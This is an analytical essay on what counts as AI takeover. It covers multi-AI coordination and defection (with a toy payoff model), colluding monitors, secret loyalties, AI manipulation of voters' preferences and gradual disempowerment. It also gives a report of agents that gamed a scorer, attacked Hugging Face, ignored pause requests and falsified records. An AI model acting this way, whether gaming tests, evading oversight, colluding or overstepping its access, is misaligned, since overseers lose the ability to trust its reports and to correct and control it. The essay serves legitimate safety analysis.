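An AI that could take over the world easily, and in many different ways, would have fewer reasons to hold back. It would have little reason to fear failure, and if it objected to one method, it could probably find another that it minded less. Its choice would then depend only on whether it preferred ruling the world to its best alternative. Carlsmith notes that this assumes slightly more than Bostrom's definition does, because an AI might be able to dominate the world in only one way and be unwilling to use it on moral grounds.

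Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent agent would have a decisive advantage if AI capabilities rose extremely fast. In a very simple model, AI improves AI at an accelerating rate, so any small lead eventually becomes arbitrarily large. He doubts that this model would hold in practice, because the first superintelligence would arrive in a world that already had many slightly weaker AIs. Competitors would own some of them, and others would be doing security and monitoring for its own developer. To stay ahead, it might have to train new AIs that were not copies of itself, and it would then need their cooperation. A takeover that began with one system could therefore come to depend on several.

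### Many systems that fail together

Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, starts from a world in which, before anything goes badly wrong, AI systems already run factories and data centres, write most code, handle complicated lawsuits and would fight any war. Their actions are too fast and complicated for people to follow, so other AI systems do most of the monitoring and even ordinary law enforcement. Christiano doesn't consider this bad in itself. Even in his optimistic futures, AI systems eventually become able to take over by acting together, but by then people have good reason to be confident that the systems won't try.

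One misbehaving system usually isn't a serious problem in such a world, because other systems would oppose it or report it to people. The danger is that they might all stop doing so at once. While takeover is impossible, even a badly misaligned system has reason to behave, since people would correct it if it didn't. But when takeover becomes possible, it becomes possible for all the systems at the same time, and they may all have the same flaw if developers trained them in similar ways. For example, they might all have learned to tamper with the measurements used to rate them and to resist correction, like the police systems that falsified their crime figures.

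These systems don't need a common goal. Each might aim only to control its own ratings, but all of them would have a reason to end human control, and whether each one acted would depend on what it expected the others to do. Christiano compares the situation to a revolt or a coup, where obedience and rebellion are both stable outcomes because people do what they expect everyone else to do.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a system gains 5 if it joins a takeover that succeeds, loses 10 if it joins one that fails, and gets 0 if it stays out. If p is the chance of success, joining pays only when

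5p − 10(1 − p) > 0,

which means that p must be above two-thirds. If every system expects the others to obey, p is close to zero and they all obey. If every system expects the others to rebel, p is close to one and they all rebel. The systems want the same things in both cases, so an observer who knew everything about their goals still couldn't say which outcome to expect.

Christiano suggests several events that could lead obedient systems to revolt. A war would make it harder for people to notice and correct problems. A few systems might misbehave openly, which would make human control look weaker and encourage others to join. Systems might also tell one another that it was time to revolt. Fewer systems would need to defect if people were easier to overpower. Christiano calls his conclusions somewhat speculative and puts their plausibility in the tens of per cent.

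An audience member asked Christiano whether AI systems might take over a single country first. He replied that this depends on what the systems want. If some would settle for 30 seconds of control over one computer, people would see small, strange failures and could learn from them. He worries that developers would respond by training later systems not to do such things, and that some systems would learn only to wait for a bigger opportunity.

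Carlsmith distinguishes coordinated power-seeking, in which AIs work together, from uncoordinated power-seeking, in which they go rogue independently. In a coordinated case, an AI that is supposed to monitor another might approve a move that it recognises as a grab for power. The two might not need to exchange messages if each correctly anticipated what the other would do. In an uncoordinated case, one company's AI goes rogue, people turn to a second company's AI for help, and that one goes rogue too, for its own reasons.

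A takeover by many AIs, whether they bargain with each other or go rogue independently, needs more explanation than a takeover by a single system. When AIs with different goals make a bargain, each has to accept a smaller share of the power, and each could have bargained with humans instead. Carlsmith asks why a large group of people doesn't steal everything that a man called Bob owns. Morality and the law are part of the reason, but the thieves would also have to organise, divide the proceeds and have some reason to choose Bob. If AIs go rogue independently, they must do so at around the same time, or people could deal with one failure before the next began.

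In either case, the chance of a takeover depends heavily on how correlated misalignment is across AIs. Suppose a takeover would need AIs from three companies, and each company has a 10 per cent chance of producing a misaligned one. The chance that all three do so is 0.1 per cent if the failures are independent and 10 per cent if they always happen together. Copies of one model are very likely to be aligned or misaligned together, and Carlsmith thinks some correlation probably also exists between successive generations of AI and between companies that use similar methods.

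### Failures that no system intends

AI systems could also collectively cause a disaster without any single system or person being the cause. Andrew Critch, who helped develop the concept of prepotence, tells several such stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. An announcement for Oregon State University's *AI alignment reading group* quotes his definition of RAAPs as processes that arise among many agents and are "not particularly sensitive to which agents carry out which parts". Critch gives wars and economies as obvious examples. If one firm closes, a competitor usually takes over its customers and the market carries on.

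In one of Critch's stories, companies automate themselves completely and trade with one another until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. The AI systems running these companies try to maximise output, and over time they use up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and the oxygen in the air. Competitive pressure drives this process, so replacing one company's AI with a more careful one would change very little.

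One objection is that a company whose AI does serve its shareholders could automate fully, join the same trade network and produce as efficiently as its rivals. It is hard to see when such a company would start spending its resources against its owners' interests, since they need water and oxygen too. The story therefore seems to need a further assumption, perhaps that the systems value output for its own sake, or that competition would bankrupt any company that acted on its owners' wishes.

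Whether this is an AI takeover depends on which assumption is made. If the systems value output for its own sake, they are pursuing a goal of their own, and together they take control of the future from people even though none of them planned to. That arguably meets the four-part definition. If the systems faithfully serve their owners but competition leaves the owners no real choice, no AI is pursuing its own goals, and the result is closer to gradual disempowerment.

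In another of Critch's stories, several AI systems become superintelligent within a few months, and each comes to manage a large part of one industry, such as construction or telecoms. To avoid conflict, groups of systems explicitly agree to divide the Earth and the space above it into cone-shaped sectors. In the first year, many people get free housing and food. By the second, they depend on the machine economy so heavily that opposing it is futile. Together, the systems control the whole future, though no single one does. This is a clearer case of collective takeover than the production web, because the systems knowingly agreed on who controls what.

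### How to count AI systems

These cases assume that an observer can tell one AI from several, but AIs are harder to count than people. Training a model produces a large set of numbers, called its weights, that determine how the model behaves. A company can run thousands of copies of the same weights at once and give each copy a different task.

Carlsmith used to treat copies as a single agent if they worked toward the same outcomes in the world and shared a common history. By that standard, a selfish person's clones would be separate agents, because each would want things for itself, whereas an altruist's clones would all be one agent. The altruist's friend would be a different agent even if they had the same values, because the friend and the altruist have no common origin. Carlsmith now suggests the simpler rule that each running copy of the weights is a separate AI.

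Carlsmith admits that the simpler rule also has odd results. A person who chats with an AI model may be dealing with several copies in turn, although it feels like one assistant. If a single copy escaped, copied itself and took over the world with the help of its copies, the rule would seem to count this as a takeover by many AIs. He is inclined to call it a takeover by one AI, because the loss of control began with a single copy.

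He thinks the more important questions are how easily the AIs can coordinate, how much they want to, and whether they are likely to be misaligned together. A thousand copies that can't communicate and each want power for themselves may be less dangerous than ten different models that share a goal and can communicate. The number of AIs doesn't change the four-part definition, but it does affect how people might prevent a takeover. For example, monitoring messages between AIs wouldn't stop a single system that could succeed alone.

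### When human control depends on AI restraint

People could come to depend on the restraint of AI systems long before any takeover. Carlsmith calls this a "global vulnerability condition", in which humanity stays in power only because people succeed in restricting what AIs can do, because AIs choose not to seek power when they have a real chance of getting it, or both. A vulnerability is local if failure wouldn't seriously risk a full loss of control. For example, an AI that could secretly protect its values from retraining, but couldn't escape or take over, would create a local vulnerability.

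Carlsmith hopes people can avoid building a single superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage. But this depends on other powerful AIs to keep any one AI in check, and they might collude with it or go rogue themselves. Guarding against takeover by one AI could therefore leave people more exposed to takeover by several. He expects the default path to superintelligent agents to lead to some kind of global vulnerability condition.

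Humanity can be vulnerable to an AI takeover without having lost control. Carlsmith compares this vulnerability to doing an experiment near a supervolcano, which might never erupt whatever the scientists do. Similarly, AIs that could take over might not want to. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) describe a similar "state of vulnerability" in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. In this state, advanced AI systems have, or could get, enough resources, permissions and abilities to cause a loss of control. The researchers argue that an ordinary malfunction could then set off a disaster, so solving alignment would not remove the danger completely. Such a disaster would not in itself be a takeover.

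### What separates a rogue system from a takeover

A rogue AI system acts outside its authorisation, but it may affect only one computer. Four questions help separate such cases from a takeover: how much of the world the system affects, how long the effects last, whether people can recover, and whether people still decide what happens next.

An AI system could affect many people, survive for years outside human control, or cause irreversible damage without taking over. A rogue system that blacked out a continent for ten hours would affect hundreds of millions of people, but engineers would restore the power and governments would decide what to do about the system. Another might hide for ten years on rented servers, earning enough to pay for them, without influencing anything outside its own accounts. A system that destroyed a city would do irreversible damage but leave the rest of the world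 under human control.

The fourth question comes closest to the definition. In a takeover, AI systems control what happens next, including whatever people try to do in response. A system that affects very little today can still be on the way to that level of control. For example, if it secretly controlled how one leading company trained its future models, it might have no visible effect on the world for months.

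Stix and colleagues offer a scale for the severity of such events. They reviewed published definitions of loss of control, found no agreement, and plotted 12 concrete scenarios from the literature on two axes. Severity measures how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence measures how hard it is to interrupt the harm. The scale has three degrees:

- **Deviation.** The event causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. It falls short of the economic damage that US agencies use to identify national-level events.
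- **Bounded loss of control.** The event causes great damage or suffering. People can contain it, but only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control.** The event is maximally severe and permanent, such as the extinction of humanity.

The scale was designed to help officials prepare for emergencies, and it is more useful for separating accidents from disasters than for identifying takeovers. Stix and colleagues leave out human disempowerment because of its "uncertain nature", so a world in which everyone survives under permanent AI rule has no clear place on the scale. They also use economic impact as a proxy for both axes, which might show no damage if AI rulers made the economy grow. They do say that their boundaries are inexact and meant to guide intuition.

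### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone on its own task. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and used it as a message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

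The agents were not trying to gain power over people. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete because of mistakes in the test. They soon found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents' efforts did not improve their scores.

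The agents were a collective in several of the senses above. Most of the activity came from copies of one unreleased model. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, estimates that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5 per cent. The agents' similar tasks also gave them a common aim, and they traded help with one another. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would give the group information, which is hard to explain if each agent cared only about its own score.

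The agents did not always cooperate, though. According to OpenAI, agents interfered with one another's work and ignored requests to pause. Some refused to take part because they judged the attack unethical. One agent hesitated because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. Refusal seems to have been uncommon, as METR found that more than 90 per cent of 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined the attack.

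The outcome was far short of a takeover, because people at the two companies could shut the agents down throughout and decided what to do about the models afterwards. A large share of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents' access the next day. Agents then broke further into OpenAI's own research systems, until a security alert on 19 July led staff to investigate and begin stopping the test runs. OpenAI isolated the main model's weights, delayed some of its training and tightened its security.

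On Apollo Research's scale, this looks like a deviation, provided the eventual harm is modest. The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or its products. But containment was slow. Agents had been leaving one another unauthorised messages since May. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity late that month, but the leaders who handled a later security incident did not grasp what it meant.

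The evidence also has limits. METR's investigation covered events only up to 13 July, so the account of how OpenAI stopped the agents comes from OpenAI. The investigators had to use AI tools that were often unreliable to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. Some agents had learned to falsify parts of their records, and the investigators found false outputs in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. All the ones they saw were small tests, but they could not rule out having missed others. Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people rather than the scorer.

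Cotra (2026), another of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, compared with the cheating that AI models were known for six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Writing in a personal capacity, she bases this on the number of agents, their cooperation, the ambition of their aims and their attempts to hide what they had done. She argues that another jump of the same size could lead agents to try to keep a hidden group running inside an AI company, and she expects leading models to be capable of this within about six months. Such a group could recruit newer models, weaken the company's security and gradually take over its AI development. If governments and armies had come to depend on the company's systems by then, the group might be able to seize power by force.

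Cotra's estimate is about how close AI systems have come to the behaviour that could produce a takeover, not how much of the world they control. The agents had made almost no progress towards that control, since they never came near to controlling a government, an army or even the company that ran them. Someone can agree with her about the trend and still say that no part of a takeover has happened. The incident is also weak evidence about long-term goals, because the agents were trying to pass a test, and METR's findings don't suggest that they had plans for the world after it.

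### People who seize power with AI

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did something nobody had asked them to do, but an AI that did exactly as it was told could also help someone seize a country, or perhaps the world. Tom Davidson and co-authors call this an AI-enabled coup. Most coups need many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or warn others. If AI systems could do their jobs, a coup leader would need far fewer willing people.

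Under the four-part definition, a leader's coup using AI is not an AI takeover as long as the AI systems serve the leader's goals and not their own. Most people might lose just as much as they would under AI rule, but the future would still depend on what at least one human wanted. Karnofsky doesn't make this distinction in his idea of defeat by AI. The two kinds of takeover call for different precautions. Better alignment, meaning AI that reliably obeys whoever controls it, would make an AI takeover less likely but could make a coup easier.

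Secret loyalties make it harder to tell who is in control. Suppose an engineer trains a model to obey her above everyone else, and a government later uses it to run its drones without knowing about this loyalty. The model follows the generals' orders for years, then turns the drones on the government when she gives the signal. To the generals, this would look just like an AI revolt. The model is misaligned from the government's point of view, but it is doing what the engineer trained it to do. Redwood Research's definition of AI takeover excludes this case, along with cases where criminals direct a stolen model.

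One way to tell a human takeover from an AI takeover is to ask what would happen if the ruler changed her mind. If the engineer ordered the drones to stand down and they obeyed, she would be in charge. If they carried on because the model had its own interpretation of what she really wanted, the model would be in charge, even if it claimed to be serving her. If she died and the model went on carrying out her last instructions for centuries, it would be following goals that a human had chosen, but no living person could change them. The four-part definition doesn't clearly settle whether those goals would still be hers or would have become the model's.

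A human coup could also turn into an AI takeover. A ruler who replaced her soldiers and officials with AI systems would have nobody to protect her if the systems stopped obeying. This would create a global vulnerability condition, in which everything depends on the systems' loyalty, which they might have been faking from the start.

### Brain emulations and mixed agents

Brain emulations would run on computers, as AIs do, but Carlsmith counts accurate ones as humans. He thinks they could help prevent an AI takeover by adding to the human labour available to monitor AIs.

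Emulations would still share some of the features that make AI systems dangerous. A million fast-running copies of one ambitious politician, cooperating perfectly, could probably seize power more easily than any human dictator has. Under Carlsmith's rule, this would count as a human takeover. That seems reasonable while the copies still think as she did, but less so if they edit themselves until they have little in common with her or anyone else. Emulations can be more or less accurate, and neither Carlsmith's rule nor the four-part definition sets the point at which an edited copy stops being human.

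Carlsmith similarly does not count an agent as an AI agent if humans make up significant parts of it. A company in which a human board makes the main decisions and AI does the rest of the work would not be an AI agent, however powerful it became. If the board came to approve everything the AI proposed, its members would still be part of the company but would no longer decide anything.

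## When the future stops responding to human preferences

Under the definition of takeover, civilisation's future is insensitive to human preferences if a change in what people wanted would not change what happens. For example, if a company's board approves everything its AI proposes, the AI may be following the board's wishes, or the board may be following the AI's. An observer can tell which only by asking whether the company would have acted differently if the board had wanted something else.

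This claim is counterfactual, meaning that it describes what would happen in circumstances that may never arise. Checking whether people are getting what they want now is not enough to establish it.

### A simple measure

The measure below is an illustration and does not come from the literature on takeover. Let X be some outcome, such as leaving half of the Earth's land wild, and let Y be an alternative, such as building on most of it. Then

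gap = P(X | people want X) − P(X | people want Y).

Both probabilities are for a world with the same rulers and technology, and only people's wishes differ. The larger the gap between the probabilities, the more people's wishes affect the outcome, and a gap of zero means they have no effect.

| Arrangement | Chance of X if people want X | Chance of X if people want Y | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary institutions | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
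| Obedient AI | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Indifferent AI that happens to favour X | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |

Ordinary institutions respond imperfectly to human preferences because of lobbying, delay and mistakes. The indifferent AI produces X for its own reasons, perhaps because forests help cool its data centres.

People who want X do best under the indifferent AI, and a survey would probably find them more satisfied than anyone else. But if they changed their minds and wanted Y, they would get it only 1 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent under ordinary institutions and 95 per cent under the obedient AI. If X and Y are the only possible outcomes and people are equally likely to want either, their average chance of getting what they want is (1 + gap)/2. That is 75 per cent under ordinary institutions, 95 per cent under the obedient AI and 50 per cent under the indifferent one, the same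 as if a coin toss decided the outcome.

The gap depends on which outcome the observer picks. For the date of the next solar eclipse, the gap is zero under every form of government, so a zero counts against a regime only if somebody could have brought about a different outcome. AI rulers might also let towns choose their own festivals and street names while ignoring everyone's preferences about energy, land and weapons. For a takeover, what matters is the gap on large questions about where civilisation goes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes control at this scale as humanity's collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. If people must be able to reset their goals, the future has to keep responding to them as those goals change.

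### Control and responsiveness are separate conditions

A future under AI control could still respond to people, and one under human control might not.

| Case | Who controls the future | Would it change if people wanted something else? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive human rule | Humans | Yes | Voters elect a new government, which changes energy policy |
| Unresponsive human rule | A few humans | Not if most people changed their minds but the rulers didn't | A dictator keeps fighting a war that the population wants to end |
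| AI rule that tracks human wishes | AI systems | Yes | AI systems run the economy and change course after a referendum |
| AI takeover | AI systems | No | AI systems carry on with their own projects whatever people want |

AI systems could make all the decisions and still respond to what people want, and a population might be content even if its wishes have no effect. Definitions based only on who holds most of the power treat the last two cases alike, while the four-part definition distinguishes them.

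One version of Critch's production web doesn't fit the table. Every AI system in it faithfully serves its owners, but what people want no longer affects the future, and nobody is directing it.

### Whose preferences count

How much the future responds to what people want can depend on whether "people" means everyone, most people or one ruler. If everyone in a dictatorship, including the dictator, turned against a war, the war would end. It would also end at once if only the dictator did, but it might well continue if everyone except the dictator did. Under this regime, a change in everyone's wishes or in the dictator's alone therefore makes a large difference to the outcome, while a change in the majority's makes a small one.

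Nearly every human regime would pass the test based on everyone's wishes, because its rulers are people too. Failing it is therefore a much stronger sign that humanity has lost control. It would mean that even a wish shared by every person, including the richest and most powerful, made no difference. This version of the test distinguishes AI takeover from an AI-enabled coup, after which the future still responds to at least one person. It resembles Critch and Krueger's test for an unstoppable technology, which supposes that everyone has agreed to stop it.

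The version that uses the majority's wishes is stricter, and democracies often fail it on particular decisions. Most citizens might want a company to turn off a data centre but be unable to force it to, because courts and property rights protect the company. Few people would call that tyranny. The more useful question is whether most citizens could change the law if they cared enough to try.

But the test that uses everyone's wishes is too easy to pass to be used alone. The world would pass even if AI systems obeyed one family and ignored the other eight billion people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that judging whether people still have influence involves a value judgement about whose interests count. Its scale of human agency does not settle how influence is distributed among people or which decisions they can still contest. No formula can settle these questions either,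 so anyone who claims that the future has stopped responding to "humanity" needs to say who is included.

Humanity as a whole also has no explicit goals. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* points out that what looks like a goal at this scale emerges from interactions among billions of people and many institutions. "If people wanted Y" is therefore best read as meaning that many individuals' wishes shifted, though some would still conflict.

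### Values from the past

Suppose that developers in 2035 train a powerful AI on the values most people hold that year, and that it follows those values faithfully from then on. By 2085 most people want something different, and the AI doesn't change what it does. The world of 2085 would be very different if people had held other values in 2035, but it doesn't depend at all on what people want in 2085.

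The definition concerns whether the wishes of living people can still change what happens. An AI that follows only the values people held in 2035 makes the future insensitive to human preferences as soon as its values are fixed, because later changes in what people want will make no difference. People may not notice until they begin to disagree with those values. Written constitutions also bind people to decisions made by the dead, but most can be amended, and living judges interpret them.

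An AI might instead follow what people would want if they thought carefully. It could refuse to carry out a decision that voters made in a panic, then give way if they still wanted the same thing once they had calmed down. That AI would be responding to people's wishes, but to ones nobody can observe directly. If it alone decided which wishes were well considered enough to count, people could not tell it apart from an AI that ignored them whenever it liked. A fixed rule would help, such as requiring the AI to carry out any decision that voters confirmed after two years.

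### When AI changes what people want

An AI that wants X and rules over people who want Y could overrule them or persuade them to want X. Bales cites the political theorist Steven Lukes for the idea that shaping someone's preferences and beliefs to suit one's own interests is a way of exercising power. AI systems could shape civilisation in this way through people who still appeared to be making the decisions.

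If an AI can determine what people want, agreement between their wishes and what happens is not evidence that people are in charge. The agreement would be just as strong if the AI had determined those wishes.

The gap can also be misleading unless the observer specifies when to measure people's wishes. For example, an AI could always carry out the result of a referendum but spend the year before each one persuading voters to want X. If voters already wanted X at the start of the year, they would still want it on polling day, but if they wanted Y, the AI would persuade them to switch to X 97 per cent of the time. The gap based on what voters want on polling day would be 1, which is perfect responsiveness, while the gap based on what they wanted a year earlier would be 1 − 0.97, or 0.03. The earlier measurement gives a much better idea of who is deciding.

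Measuring earlier doesn't completely solve the problem, because parents, schools, advertisers and friends have already shaped everyone's preferences. An AI might also persuade people by telling them something true. If it showed voters that a dam was about to collapse and they dropped their plan to build houses below it, their change of mind would increase their control over what happened to them.

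A test therefore has to distinguish informing people from manipulating them. One way is to check whether the AI relied on false beliefs or hid relevant facts, and whether people would still accept the change in their views if they knew how the AI had brought it about. Another is to check whether the AI always argues for the same outcome, which is more suspicious than arguing for or against it depending on the facts. These signs are imperfect, and a sufficiently persuasive AI might be able to fake them all.

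### Responsiveness that could stop at any time

The obedient AI in the first table has a gap of 0.9, far better than that of ordinary institutions. But if it obeys only because it chooses to, people keep their influence only until it chooses otherwise. Bales draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit for the view that one party can hold power over another without ever using it. On this view, a tenant is in her landlord's power if he could evict her at will, even if he is kind and always does what she asks. People who depend on an AI in this way are not secure, whether or not their dependence counts as domination.

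Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year the AI has a 2 per cent chance of permanently ceasing to respond to what people want. The chance that it still responds after 50 years is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent. The expected gap is then 0.9 × 0.36, or about 0.33, which is less than the 0.5 of ordinary institutions if those have not changed. That assumption is generous to them, since human institutions also decay, sometimes quickly.

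How AI rule compares with human rule therefore depends partly on what would happen if the rulers stopped caring about people. Voters can remove a government that ignores them because soldiers, judges and officials will usually act on the election result. People under AI rule would need a similar safeguard. Bales mentions that AI systems that cared about people might build institutions to restrain those that didn't. People would then rely less on the goodwill of any one system, but they would still need enough of the systems to keep caring about them.

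### How responsiveness could fade without a seizure

The future could also stop responding to human preferences without any AI's goals changing. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described one way this could happen, which they called gradual disempowerment. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, by thezvi, explains their argument at length and largely endorses it.

Kulveit and colleagues begin with the large systems that shape people's lives, mainly the economy, the state and culture. These generally serve human interests fairly well, partly because people control them explicitly, as when they vote or choose what to buy, and partly because the systems depend on human labour and thought. A king who let his peasants starve would soon have had no taxes or army, whether or not the peasants could vote. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because it has always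 existed.

AI could remove the need for people one decision at a time. For example, a port company might replace its dockers with machines because a rival has done so and charges less. The decision may be sensible, and nobody at the company intends to weaken anyone's influence, but the dockers could no longer stop the country's trade by going on strike. If most industries do the same, strikes lose their force. Soldiers and officials have a similar influence because a government can't carry out orders they refuse to follow. thezvi adds that automation would weaken people's ability to rebel, which has limited how badly rulers could treat them.

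States might also come to need their populations less. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out that a state's influence has historically rested on its wealth and population size. If AI agents can do the work of skilled employees, they argue, a state's power will depend more on how capable its AI systems are and how many advanced chips it has for running them. A government could then neglect its citizens' health and education without becoming weaker than its rivals.

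People would still have their votes and their money, but Kulveit and colleagues expect these to lose influence too. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. People without wages have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what they want. And wherever a system already rewards something harmful, such as getting people to spend too much time on screens, AI will probably pursue the reward more effectively than human employees would, since some employees have moral objections and most get tired.

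A loss of influence in one system can spread to the others. For example, voters might press the state to protect jobs, but companies that profit from automation could use their money to lobby against this and fund campaigns that made automation seem natural and good. If they won, they would become richer and could lobby harder. States might also use AI to influence what their citizens believe, which would make it harder for people to organise. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes the process as many local handovers, often rational ones, that gradually accumulate.

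At the end of this process, people can no longer command resources or influence what happens, and they may not even be able to feed themselves. No AI has to disobey an instruction, revolt or conspire with other AIs for this to happen. thezvi thinks the argument also needs a premise that the original paper left unstated: AI systems that must keep checking with a human owner are slower than those that needn't, so competition will favour owners who let their systems act alone. Whether the result counts as a "takeover" is disputed, but people's wishes would no longer matter either way.

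### Does the argument need misaligned AI?

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a detailed critique on the Alignment Forum, argues that the convincing versions of the story either depend on misaligned AI or leave a small group of humans in power. Its author wrote it in only a couple of days and calls it very rough, but it has the most specific objections to each step.

The economic objection is that losing wages doesn't mean losing income. If AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. If the systems do earn wages, competition may push their wages down to the cost of the computing power they run on, because anyone can make more copies. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people. On this view, most people might lose their economic power, but there is no reason why everyone would.

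Human wealth would then protect human culture. AI systems might produce nearly all films, books and arguments, but humans would still be the customers and could refuse anything that harmed them. If AI entertainment ruined some people's lives, they would lose status, and others would copy those who were doing well.

The critique's main argument concerns the dozens of people who control the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. If their AI systems were aligned and truthful, those systems would warn them that they were about to lose everything, and a group that small could probably agree to stop. The critique includes a guess, unsupported by any model or data, that a world where AI is aligned and every human still loses power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

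Defenders of the argument can reply that people can have income without control. British tax officials still collect customs duties in the king's name, but he no longer decides how the money is spent. Similarly, AI systems could invest a family's fortune on its behalf while the family understood less and less of what the systems were doing with it. Property rights also depend on a state to enforce them. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives only on investments has nothing to fall back on if the state stops protecting those investments.

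The example of kings can also support the other side. English kings lost their power in open conflict, not through a slow process that nobody noticed. Parliament's side fought Charles I in a civil war and executed him, and James II fled from an invading army. An AI version of that history would look more like an ordinary takeover than like gradual disempowerment.

The reply about culture is stronger, because consumers can reject what they dislike, but culture shapes their tastes. If AI systems produced most of what people watched and read, people might come to want whatever those systems supplied, and their spending would be a poor safeguard. This would be a version of the manipulated referendum, with no single AI planning the campaign. The critique concedes that ideas that made people unproductive tended to die out with the societies that adopted them, and that this check disappears once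 nobody's work is needed.

A leader with a perfectly truthful adviser might also choose to give up control eventually. She could accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting her AI do as it pleased afterwards, especially if she would otherwise fall behind rivals who were making similar bargains.

Much of this disagreement depends on whose preferences count. If a few dozen people kept control, the future would pass the test that uses everyone's wishes but fail the one that uses the majority's. The critique would be right that humanity as a whole had not lost its influence, but most people's preferences would make no more difference than they would under AI rule. Defenders need a further argument to show that even the few dozen would lose control, and the best candidate so far is the one about the bargains of short-sighted leaders.

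The critique tries to strengthen the case with a story about AI systems that are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power. About 20 leading AI companies compete, and people who let their AI systems spend some resources on the systems' own worthless projects gain an advantage over those who don't. These people gradually adopt beliefs that justify this, such as that nobody can say an AI's wish to make paperclips is a bad use of resources. The author found this version more convincing than expected. But it requires the misalignment to last for years while millions of very capable AI systems work on fixing it, and they might well succeed.

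### Would people see it coming and resist?

The economist Tyler Cowen shares Hanson's doubt that humans were ever in control, and adds that nothing suggests AI systems will collude against them. He expects checks and balances to continue indefinitely. thezvi replies that human wishes mattered even with nobody in overall control, because power required people's cooperation and they could replace a system that failed them badly enough. thezvi also argues that humans could lose this influence without AIs colluding, since competition between AIs would be enough. Checks and balances among AIs might not protect humans, just as those among humans don't protect monkeys.

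Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, accepts that gradual accounts improve on older ones by including the economy, culture and politics. But he objects that they treat society as something that technology acts on, and include only feedback that makes things worse. People would interpret what was happening, organise and fight back. Their expectations could matter as much as the technology, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can cause a run that makes it fail. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect very advanced AI, possibly before such AI exists.

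In the passages that thezvi quotes, Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect the combined pressure of the three systems to overcome it. The disagreement is therefore about how strong the resistance would be and whether it would weaken as people lost influence.

In a toy model with invented numbers, the gap starts at 0.5 and automation removes 5 per cent of the remaining gap each year.

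- With no resistance, the gap falls to about 0.06 after 40 years and keeps falling towards zero.
- If people also win back 5 per cent of the lost ground each year, it settles at 0.25. They have lost half their influence but keep the rest.
- If their ability to win back ground shrinks in proportion to their influence, so that it is 5 per cent when the gap is 0.5 but only 2.5 per cent when it is 0.25, the gap never settles. It is about 0.16 after 40 years and 0.08 after a century.

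Jedlička's historical examples make the scenario with no resistance hard to believe, but they don't show which of the other two is more realistic. He presents them as aids to thinking rather than predictions. Past movements against new technology also had leverage that AI might remove, because the protesters were often workers the economy needed.

The critique on the Alignment Forum suggests leaving most of the work until the problem appears, because a gradual process gives people time to understand it and AI advisers to help them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that waiting would work. In its speculative account, governments keep turning to emergencies such as the collapse of an industry, while the slow decline in people's economic role never becomes urgent enough to deal with. Elections continue, and representatives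 approve what the algorithms recommend. The account plausibly describes how governments set priorities, but it offers little evidence about how fast people's influence would decline or whether voters would tolerate it.

### Early evidence

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a chain of events in which generally capable AI displaces human labour and people then lose their autonomy. In the scenario it draws on, people without jobs can no longer afford basic necessities. The chain shows where someone might intervene, for example by guaranteeing incomes. But the paper describes the links in words and does not test whether one leads to the next.

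Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations between consumers and Anthropic's AI model Claude. They used an automated tool to study patterns without reading the conversations. They counted a conversation as potentially disempowering if it could distort the user's beliefs about reality, or lead the user to hand over to the AI either moral judgements or personal decisions that depended on their values. In one pattern, users asked Claude to write complete romantic messages and say when to send them, and appeared to send the messages unchanged. Some later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

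Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, or fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In separate data from users who submitted feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not explain the rise, which might reflect a change in who gave feedback.

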